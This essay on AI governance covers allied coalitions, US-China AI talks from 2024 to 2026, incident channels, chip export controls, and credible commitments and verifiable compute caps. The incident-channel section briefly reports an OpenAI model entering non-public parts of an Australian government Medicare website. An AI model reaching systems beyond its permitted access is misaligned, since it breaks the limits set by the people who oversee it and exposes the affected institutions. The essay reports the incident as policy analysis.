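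None of these plans and agreements would give the allies a vote that could stop the United States.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the United States gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies (Amodei) | Each government for itself | Rationing of chips among members, and some uses of AI at home |
| Coalition defense (Zelikow and colleagues) | Washington, for American threat assessments | Some secrecy |
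| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Washington, after consultation | Sole access to the best models, and easy secrecy |
| Pax Silica | Each government for itself | Nothing enforceable |
| Paris Call | Each signatory for itself | Nothing, since it did not sign |

Recent American conduct makes the missing vote more important. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration announced worldwide limits on AI chip exports. The rule let 18 allies and partners buy freely but capped sales to others, including Poland, a NATO member. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May. In August, Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies. He was using access to chips, which Amodei's coalition would guarantee to its members, to press allies to change their laws.

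The European Union accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports in the same year. In a joint statement with Washington, it also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and align its technology security rules with American ones. Membership in Pax Silica did not protect countries from similar pressure. Days after Britain signed the founding declaration, reports emerged that Washington had suspended a separate technology agreement with it over trade disputes. In January 2026 Trump threatened Britain and seven other European countries with tariffs for opposing his attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark.

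He could also loosen the controls on China without his partners' agreement. On December 8, 2025, four days before the Pax Silica signing, he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, then among its more powerful products, to approved Chinese customers, and that the US government would take a quarter of the revenue. Allies had restricted their own companies' sales at Washington's request but had no formal means of objecting.

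Ikenberry saw such behavior as a threat to the order as early as 2017, when he wrote in Foreign Affairs that a hostile revisionist power had arrived, but that "it sits in the Oval Office". His theory has more trouble explaining why the constraints gave way. He had expected the openness of American democracy to make the country's promises believable, but after 2024 that openness gave the allies plenty of warning without protecting them.

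Some limits did work, though they came mostly from outside the alliances. Trump withdrew the Greenland tariffs within days, after European governments discussed retaliation, financial markets fell, and he met with NATO's secretary-general. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency-powers law, in a case brought by American businesses and several states. He replaced some of them under other laws. The ruling partly supports Ikenberry's argument that domestic courts and companies would restrain a democratic leader. For frontier AI, an act of Congress guaranteeing allies' access to chips would probably be worth more to them than another declaration, because a president could not repeal it without Congress.

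Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, objects to the entente's moral premise that good democracies must stop bad autocracies. It asks why anyone should trust the American military with powers that Amodei fears others having. Even allies who trust American intentions more than the magazine does may want protection in case the American government changes.

### Restraint, provocation or a later settlement

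Supporters of a coalition expect that a large enough lead would restrain China. They think China would have less to gain from racing and the democracies could take more care. In a May 2026 paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies already had a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task was not to squander it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it competes with Chinese developers that give their models away.

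Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected this reasoning soon after Amodei proposed the entente. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argued that nobody knew how to control artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most mental work. The country that won the race would therefore lose control of the result along with everyone else. He thought the United States and China each had reason, even without trusting the other, to restrict such systems at home and build more limited AI tools instead. Amodei's 2026 shift toward slowing down incorporates part of this criticism, but he still thinks careful developers can make powerful AI safe.

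Others fear that the lead itself would be dangerous. Bauschard, an American debate coach and writer, warns that an overwhelming American advantage could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. China might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI companies. He still does not want the United States to stop developing AI.

Beijing's first response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...". Such statements are easy to make, and the Chinese government would have reason to make them whether or not it felt threatened. But Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, identified a real difficulty in the plan when he objected that Amodei admitted the need for China's cooperation while trying to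 slow China down and widen the American lead.

Belfield thought a coalition could prepare the way for an agreement. He ruled out Chinese membership because of the risk of espionage, and called a joint American-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". But members of an allied partnership would have to tell one another about planned training runs, their size and the results of safety tests, and they could pass some of that information to Beijing. A surprise attack would also be harder to prepare in secret if allied governments and companies had to take part. The partnership might eventually become the main place for arms-control inspections.

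His argument depends on the allies knowing what the project is doing and being able to speak about it. Their presence would reassure China much less if Washington made the decisions and told them later. Giving allies a real voice would therefore also improve the chances of a settlement with China.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes using the coalition's strength more directly, with the United States threatening to throttle trade to obtain limits on both sides. He argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. The original entente fails this condition because it was meant to end with its adversaries giving up the competition. American terms in 1946 had a similar flaw, and the Soviet Union accepted limits on its long-range missiles only after it had caught up.

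NATO's 1979 offer to negotiate over the missiles it was about to deploy is a more hopeful precedent, since it eventually led to the INF Treaty. But that took eight years and required a Soviet leader who was already changing his country's policy, while in September 2026 Amodei hoped a slowdown might gain "an extra year or two".

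## Talks between the United States and China on AI

The proposed coalitions exclude China, at least at first, but the United States and China have discussed AI directly since 2024. They have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by American accounts, to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have not agreed to any verifiable limits on AI systems. During the same months, both governments moved to restrict technology exports.

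### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and diplomats led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

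The one substantive result of that period came on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment, and a State Department official had publicly asked China and Russia that May to match it.

The Lima statement required little of either government, since neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. It included no way to verify compliance, and it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software that interprets radar signals or recommends targets could still influence what a president believes in the few minutes available to decide.

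### Beijing, May 2026

AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said on May 19 that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments also adopted the phrase "strategic stability" to describe their overall relationship. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes this stability as based on "fairness and reciprocity". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the American and Chinese accounts and concludes that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine.

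China had a new reason to talk after April, when Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations its model Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says that Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives Beijing a real incentive to agree on practices for misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. She also expects Beijing to keep pushing Chinese companies to develop and deploy AI agents quickly.

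Paul Triolo, another contributor to the same forum, suggested that the United States consider helping China use such models for defense, so that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would not leave out a major country. This would go well beyond talks, because the United States would be giving its rival something of value. Neither government has announced any such plan.

Diplomats had run the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators took over in 2026. According to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai, this was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel, and they would probably steer the discussion toward export controls. A dialogue attached to trade talks will probably meet more regularly than the one in Geneva did, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it.

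### The September agreement

According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), Reuters reported in July that the United States and China planned to discuss the risks of their most advanced models before Xi came to Washington. The two sides met in New York on September 20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng were there to negotiate on trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

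Xi's state visit followed on September 23–25. At its end the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate statements they published, and the quoted sentences match almost word for word, except on a few points.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
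| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Further subjects | Testing before release and human control, according to Bessent | None listed |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese government did not use it in its own statement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also refers only to AI. The difference probably does not affect what the talks cover, because Trump uses his term for the whole technology. But it shows that the two governments had not settled on a common text, even for a paragraph that committed them to very little.

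The two governments seem to want different things from the forum. Beijing called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

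Bessent described a fuller agenda in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

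Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent proposes, is a modest step, because each side could describe how it tests without showing the other a model or a result. The American and British AI safety institutes went further, since their joint tests required companies to give a foreign government access to unreleased products. Exchanging methods could still be useful, because the two countries could agree on tests more easily later if each side already knows what the other measures.

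The first round has already met if the New York session counts as the first round. China's Commerce Ministry described that session as the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and both governments' references to a "next" exchange are consistent with this. By November 17 the governments had not announced a date for the round they had promised for that month. Before the presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said their meeting would advance the dialogue, but he did not mention a separate session in his reported remarks after the trip.

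### An alert channel without a trigger

Commentators have compared the incident channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline, but the 1963 agreement that created the hotline specified its equipment and the route of its cables. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it, what they would have to report, or what either should do after receiving an alert.

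Bessent has said that each side should swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. This rule would be hard to apply in some cases. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The model was American and the target was Australian, so it is doubtful that the rule would require Washington to warn Beijing. Chinese companies also publish models that anyone can download, and Bessent complains that attackers use them. If a foreign criminal used a downloaded model in an attack, Beijing might reasonably deny that the incident involved its own model.

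The United States and the Soviet Union wrote such a rule for nuclear weapons in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They also promised to warn each other if their missile-detection systems picked up unidentified objects that could create a risk of war. Officials could recognize these events, but an AI incident may look like an ordinary computer intrusion for days. A government that discovers one might also be reluctant to tell a rival which of its systems had failed.

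In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he thinks distrust may prevent even those. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the two governments develop a habit of talking before they need to.

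Past experience supports that advice. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a telephone link. At the September summit the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw this emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Officials who know one another may well answer the phone more readily, but only an actual dispute will show whether Beijing lets them.

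### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He described the agreement in different ways during the interview, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

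These versions would have different effects. Warships and air-defense batteries have had automatic modes for decades, because people cannot react fast enough to a salvo of missiles. A rule about "any" decision would forbid those modes, but one about "major" actions would not. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who spends twenty seconds approving a list of targets compiled by software is involved in the strike, though the software may have made most of the choices.

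The two governments have used different vocabulary in the past. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not ban such weapons. China told a United Nations group in 2022 that it favored prohibiting autonomous weapons that were lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by themselves, but few weapons would meet all five criteria. In February 2026 both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 governments supported at a conference in Spain.

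Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. Unlike the Lima statement, it extends beyond nuclear weapons. But it is less firm, because the public knows it mainly through a television interview, whereas the Lima statement had official wording. Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect the Shenzhen understanding.

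The four depths of tie range from talks to pooled assets. Every step so far belongs at the shallow end.

| Step | What the governments accepted | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | One meeting | Talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A promise without checks, short of a verified limit |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Future government talks | Talks |
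| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Talks and an alert channel, with its rules unwritten |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action, by Bessent's account | A promise without checks, short of a verified limit |

The United States and China have no verified limits on AI, no joint AI institution and no pooled assets. Neither has promised to cap its computing power, delay a model, submit to inspection or accept the decisions of a common body. Either could leave the talks at any time without giving up anything else.

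### Chips and counter-measures

The two governments use much stronger tools against each other. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licenses for selling China the best AI chips and the equipment to make them. Its first rule relied partly on how fast chips exchange data with one another. Nvidia then designed versions with slower connections for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the department replaced that test with measures of total processing power and of processing power relative to chip size, which covered the new versions. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December it approved sales of the more powerful H200.

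Lee writes that Beijing slowed purchases of the H200 while officials argued over whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on the United States. Chinese AI companies want the chips because domestic ones cannot yet replace them for some work, but security officials will tolerate them only as a stopgap. Bessent confirmed in November that China had placed few orders. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, and thought China was probably many years behind.

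On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again by restricting China's access to advanced chips in data centers abroad, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent said the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the main tests of the détente.

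China's strongest response has been to restrict mineral exports. In October 2025 it announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export goods containing even traces of certain Chinese rare earths, and that it would review uses in advanced chips case by case. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, and China suspended the new rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted Chinese firms.

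The Busan truce is the closest thing the two countries have to a binding arrangement related to AI. Each side can see whether the other is complying, because its own companies apply for the licenses, and a government that breaks the truce can expect the other's restrictions to return. Arms limits work in a similar way. But the truce only limits what the two countries withhold from each other, not what they build. Triolo thought the main purpose of the May summit was to reaffirm the truce, but the summit does not appear to have done so, and in September the presidents extended it by only two months. Its future may depend on their next meeting, in Miami in mid-December.

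On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover installing restricted models abroad but would let foreigners keep using them through websites and apps. It would exempt technology that developers had already made public, protecting the open models that have won Chinese companies many foreign users. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect. If China adopts the draft, both countries will have licensing systems they can tighten or relax in negotiations with each other.

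Ikenberry's theory relies on partners gaining more to lose over time, but the United States and China are deliberately reducing what they would lose. Washington limits Chinese access to American chips, and Beijing, which wants technological self-reliance, has been slow to let its companies depend on them. The boards the two governments created in 2026 to manage tariffs and investment may deepen trade in farm products and consumer goods, but the tariff cuts cover only goods that neither side considers sensitive.

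### Larger forums

Both countries belong to international bodies that could take up AI, and in 2024 they supported each other's UN General Assembly resolutions on AI. American policy has since changed, and in February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the members of a scientific panel on AI that the United Nations had created in 2025.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at an annual AI conference in Shanghai. China suggested Shanghai as the headquarters, presented the organization as open to all countries, and stressed sharing AI with poorer ones. At the 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). These countries are likely to join the organization, since few of them have leading AI companies and many would welcome cheap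 models and training.

Chinese state media claimed that these partnerships frightened Washington into holding the September talks. That explanation is flattering to Beijing, and American alarm over cyberattacks and runaway agents is at least as plausible a cause. Even so, an organization based in Shanghai could compete with Pax Silica for countries that belong to neither side. It would be a joint institution in form, but without the United States it would bind China only to its partners and would not narrow the gap between the two leading AI powers.

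On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20, a group of large economies, includes both the United States and China. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI.

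The G20 decides by consensus and has no permanent staff, so a compact would probably be a statement of principles that each government carries out itself. The United States, which chairs the group in 2026, has asked it not to govern AI. Human oversight is the most promising of Burnham's subjects because Trump and Xi have reportedly accepted a version of it. A G20 text could clarify whether that oversight covers every military decision or only major ones, and could record China's agreement in wording Beijing had approved.

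## Could the United States make binding promises to China about frontier AI?

The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in 2026 leave each free to build whatever it likes. A deeper tie would need promises about what each country will build or how it will use a large lead. The American promise is harder to design because the United States is ahead, and the promise would have to hold when the country could most easily get away with breaking it.

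### The Manhattan Trap

The usual military argument for a crash American program is that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might give its first owner an advantage that no other army could counter, so the United States must build it before China does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accepted this claim for the sake of argument and asked what China would do if it believed the same thing.

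If superintelligence could take away China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, a Chinese government that saw this coming would have reason to use force first. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, says China would have to "accept permanent subordination to US power, or take military action". China might use cyberattacks or missiles against data centers and chip plants rather than begin a full nuclear war, hoping that Washington would not answer a limited attack with an unlimited one.

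Katzke and Futerman consider three ways an American project might escape this danger, and doubt all of them. China might fail to notice how important superintelligence was, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide the project, but huge data centers are hard to hide, and even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to Soviet spies. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Espionage would not remove the danger either, because if Chinese spies could steal the research, the American lead would disappear, and if they could not, China would have more reason to attack.

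They also argue that a system able to defeat every army would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and that the few people controlling it would have as much power over other Americans as over foreigners.

From this Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* to it and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so it should hold back whenever *q* is above one in nine. This is why they think verification can be far from perfect.

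The result depends heavily on valuing winning alone at 2. If it were worth 9, a government would need to be more than 50 percent confident in its rival, and at 10 or more, no amount of confidence would be enough. Katzke and Futerman describe such a case. An American government would go ahead if it saw a 10 percent risk of losing control of superintelligence and a 20 percent risk that China would otherwise build it. They reply that the risks of war and of tyranny at home reverse this result. The weakest point in the argument is the assumption that leaders would count those risks in full.

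The danger of a Chinese attack is also uncertain. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays that differ on how far AI would upset the nuclear balance. The political scientist James Fearon argues that no government could be confident of destroying a well-protected nuclear force in a single strike, because it could never rehearse the attack and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems or deliver bombs by other routes. Karl Mueller of RAND answers that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could still start a war. He adds, however, that Beijing might be content to let the United States develop advanced AI first and then copy it.

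Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a tool that will improve many industries and services, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence. If so, Beijing may not yet think that anyone can win the contest outright, which would give the United States time to make promises before anyone is frightened enough to attack.

### What makes a promise believable

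In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give the fullest account of what such promises would involve. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every other state and keep doing so. Showing restraint after gaining that advantage is a separate strategy from agreeing not to build the technology at all.

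They start from the theory of costly signals, which Fearon helped develop in the 1990s. A promise alone proves little, because a government planning to attack would make the same one. It can be more convincing if it exposes the government to some loss, but the effect depends on when the loss comes.

| Type of cost | When the United States pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge, with its reputation at stake |
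| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops in a crisis |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers some or all of the money by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds as security |

A foreclosure guarantee goes further than any of these by making it very difficult or impossible to exploit the advantage, for example by building AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or that reliably refuse to use them against another country. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would need no other reassurance. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and an outsider would have to check both that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. A system that would not help attack China might still help build a successor that would, or invent a useful material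 that ended up in a weapon.

Two problems affect all of these methods. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that the consequences of breaking a promise may look serious today but trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A damaged reputation, for example, matters less to a government that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions may change because voters replace it or because its leaders develop new ambitions as dominance comes within reach.

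### A worked example

A simple example with illustrative numbers, based on the model in Patell and Guest's appendix, shows how the conditions fit together. Suppose that China would lose 100 if the United States exploited a decisive advantage, and that each country would lose 20 in a preventive war. China does better to attack if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 20 percent, because its expected loss from not attacking is then more than 20.

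Suppose also that China sees a 30 percent chance that an aggressive government will be in office in Washington when the advantage arrives. Waiting then gives China an expected loss of 30, so it attacks. To prevent the attack, the United States makes a promise that carries a penalty of 50 if broken. An aggressive government that would gain 40 by exploiting its lead keeps the promise, because breaking it would leave the government 10 worse off. China no longer has to worry about who is in office, so it waits.

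If the gain rises to 80, the same government would break the promise and come out 30 ahead. China can work this out beforehand, so the promise does not reassure it, and the expected loss from waiting returns to 30.

| | Gain of 40 | Gain of 80 | Gain of 80, with an uncertain lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| American penalty for breaking the promise | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| An aggressive American government would | Keep the promise | Break it | Break it |
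| China's expected loss from waiting | 0 | 30 | 9 |
| Cost of war to China | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| China's better choice | Wait | Attack | Wait |

The last column adds the kind of doubt that Patell and Guest consider more realistic. Suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it. Multiplying these by the 30 percent chance of an aggressive government gives 9 percent, well below the threshold, so China waits even though the promise itself would fail.

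The main finding is that restraint is very hard to make credible if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. If the rival is unsure on either point, the United States only has to keep the rival's fear below the level at which war looks better than peace. A rival that expects to catch up may also need reassurance for only a few years.

With the same numbers, sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one. A restrained government would spend up to 20 on an unrecoverable gesture of goodwill, because that is the cost of the war it wants to avoid. An aggressive government would spend up to 100, because it would avoid the war and then collect 80. Any gesture expensive enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Tying hands does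 not usually reveal the government's character either, since both kinds would make the promise, but if the penalty for breaking it is large enough, China does not need to know which kind it faces.

A promise that depends on a government's character can fail if that character changes (type shift). If each presidential election carried a 12 percent chance of bringing in an aggressive government, China would face an expected loss of 12 over one election, which it would tolerate, and about 23 over two, which it would not.

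### What Washington could offer

Some of the measures Patell and Guest suggest need no new technology. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. The Defense Department could stop using "waived" status, which limits knowledge of some secret weapons programs to a few members of Congress, for weapons developed with AI. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike.

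Each measure is weak alone, but Patell and Guest hope that several together might succeed. Bills to strengthen Congress's role in decisions to go to war failed in 2014, 2021 and 2023. The 2014 bill defined a significant conflict partly as one lasting more than a week, and an AI-enabled attack might be over much sooner. New rules for secret AI weapons might also alarm Beijing by suggesting that such weapons were close.

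Their stronger proposals are speculative. The United States could put many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked China, the host could seize or destroy them. This would reverse Belfield's allied partnership, which put the shared cluster on American soil. With an ordinary deposit, the depositor can behave well until it gets its money back and then attack. The chips would avoid this weakness because they could stay abroad indefinitely while remaining useful. But it would take an enormous number of chips to outweigh the gains from dominance, and an American government strong enough to attack China might be able to recover them by force.

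They also consider "active shields", weapons that cannot fire unless an enemy has attacked first. A computer would have to detect the attack, and both the owner and the enemy would have reasons to fool it. A missile that shuts down when it enters a particular country's airspace is easier to build, since it only has to detect its own location. Another idea is to have American data centers or weapons lock automatically if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

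Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such devices today. But they make a good case that restraint would serve American interests. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes chose nuclear forces that made a crisis safer over forces that would have made victory more likely, because a war would have been worse for it than the concession.

Mueller thinks rewards work best when they last as long as the other side behaves well. He warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals notice actions more than words. Some reassurance also conflicts with defense. Data centers that China could easily destroy might reassure Beijing, but they would tempt it or others to attack. He thinks much depends on what leaders expect, so his easiest suggestion to carry out is that the country in the lead stop exaggerating what AI will do for its armed forces.

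### Limits that both sides can check

Everything so far concerns American promises about the use of power. Agreements that include China could instead limit what both countries build, so that neither gets the advantage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of AI training runs and restricts dangerous research, while people go on using existing systems. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, who also worked on that proposal, lists what governments would have to do:

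- ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing;
- move all large clusters of AI chips into data centers that others can monitor;
- develop tamper-resistant ways to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one;
- track new chips from the factory, so that none go to unmonitored sites;
- restrict research that would make the cap useless, such as better general-purpose training methods or ways to spread training over many small sites;
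- let other countries verify all of this.

The limit has to fall on training because a finished model is easy to hide. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one portable drive, and developers save many copies during training. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could watch a missile being destroyed and know it was gone, but Barnett points out that nobody can yet prove that a model is gone. An agreement reached after a dangerous system existed would require monitoring even small groups of chips indefinitely.

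The cap would also become less effective over time. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. A run that takes 100,000 chips today would therefore take about 11,000 in two years at the low estimate, and fewer than 30 at the high one. For this reason, Barnett wants limits on research too, perhaps checked through regular interviews with the leading researchers. Relatively few people can advance the field, so other countries would probably notice if many of them vanished into a secret program. This check would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

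Inspectors would need to learn enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they threatened the other side's security. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this the transparency–security tradeoff and think it is the main reason arms control is rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because armies and businesses use the same systems. They suggest instead that leading states and companies act as a cartel and enforce common standards, such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware, that would distinguish military AI from civilian AI.

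Katzke and Futerman agree that AI in general is in this position but think a superintelligence project would stand out, because it would need the largest data centers and would not yet be part of the economy. That was easier to argue in 2024 than it is now, when companies train their most advanced models to sell them and the same firms supply armed forces. With a cap on size, inspectors would not have to judge a project's purpose, which the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants also wanted to avoid with uranium plants, but they would still have to enter commercially and militarily sensitive buildings.

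Governments could do some of the checking from outside, using satellite images, electricity records and records of chip sales. If they trusted no method of monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, though they would lose the use of the chips. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that hostile states will accept intrusive inspection. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, since Moscow agreed to the inspections when Gorbachev was already opening up the country.

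A verified limit would require little shared control over AI, because each government would run its own data centers. But the two governments would have to lower the limit as methods improved, so a fixed number in a treaty would not be enough. They would need at least a small standing body with the power to change the rules, which is more than the nuclear agreements of 1972 required.

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In an interview published as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project described the plan as a verified deal to slow down, be very open about research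 and spread AI widely. He called it the least bad plan he knew of. He thought the economy might double every year even under this slowdown.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests "AI safety in parallel" as a modest alternative for governments that will not make a binding agreement. It could reduce the risk of accidents, but it would not limit how either country used a lead in AI.

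### Limits with a way out

A permanent cap would require both countries to give up the benefits of better AI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how a cap might end. He reviewed eight earlier agreements or pairs of agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found that none set particular conditions for ending the agreement entirely. They mostly set terms for a member that wants to leave early.

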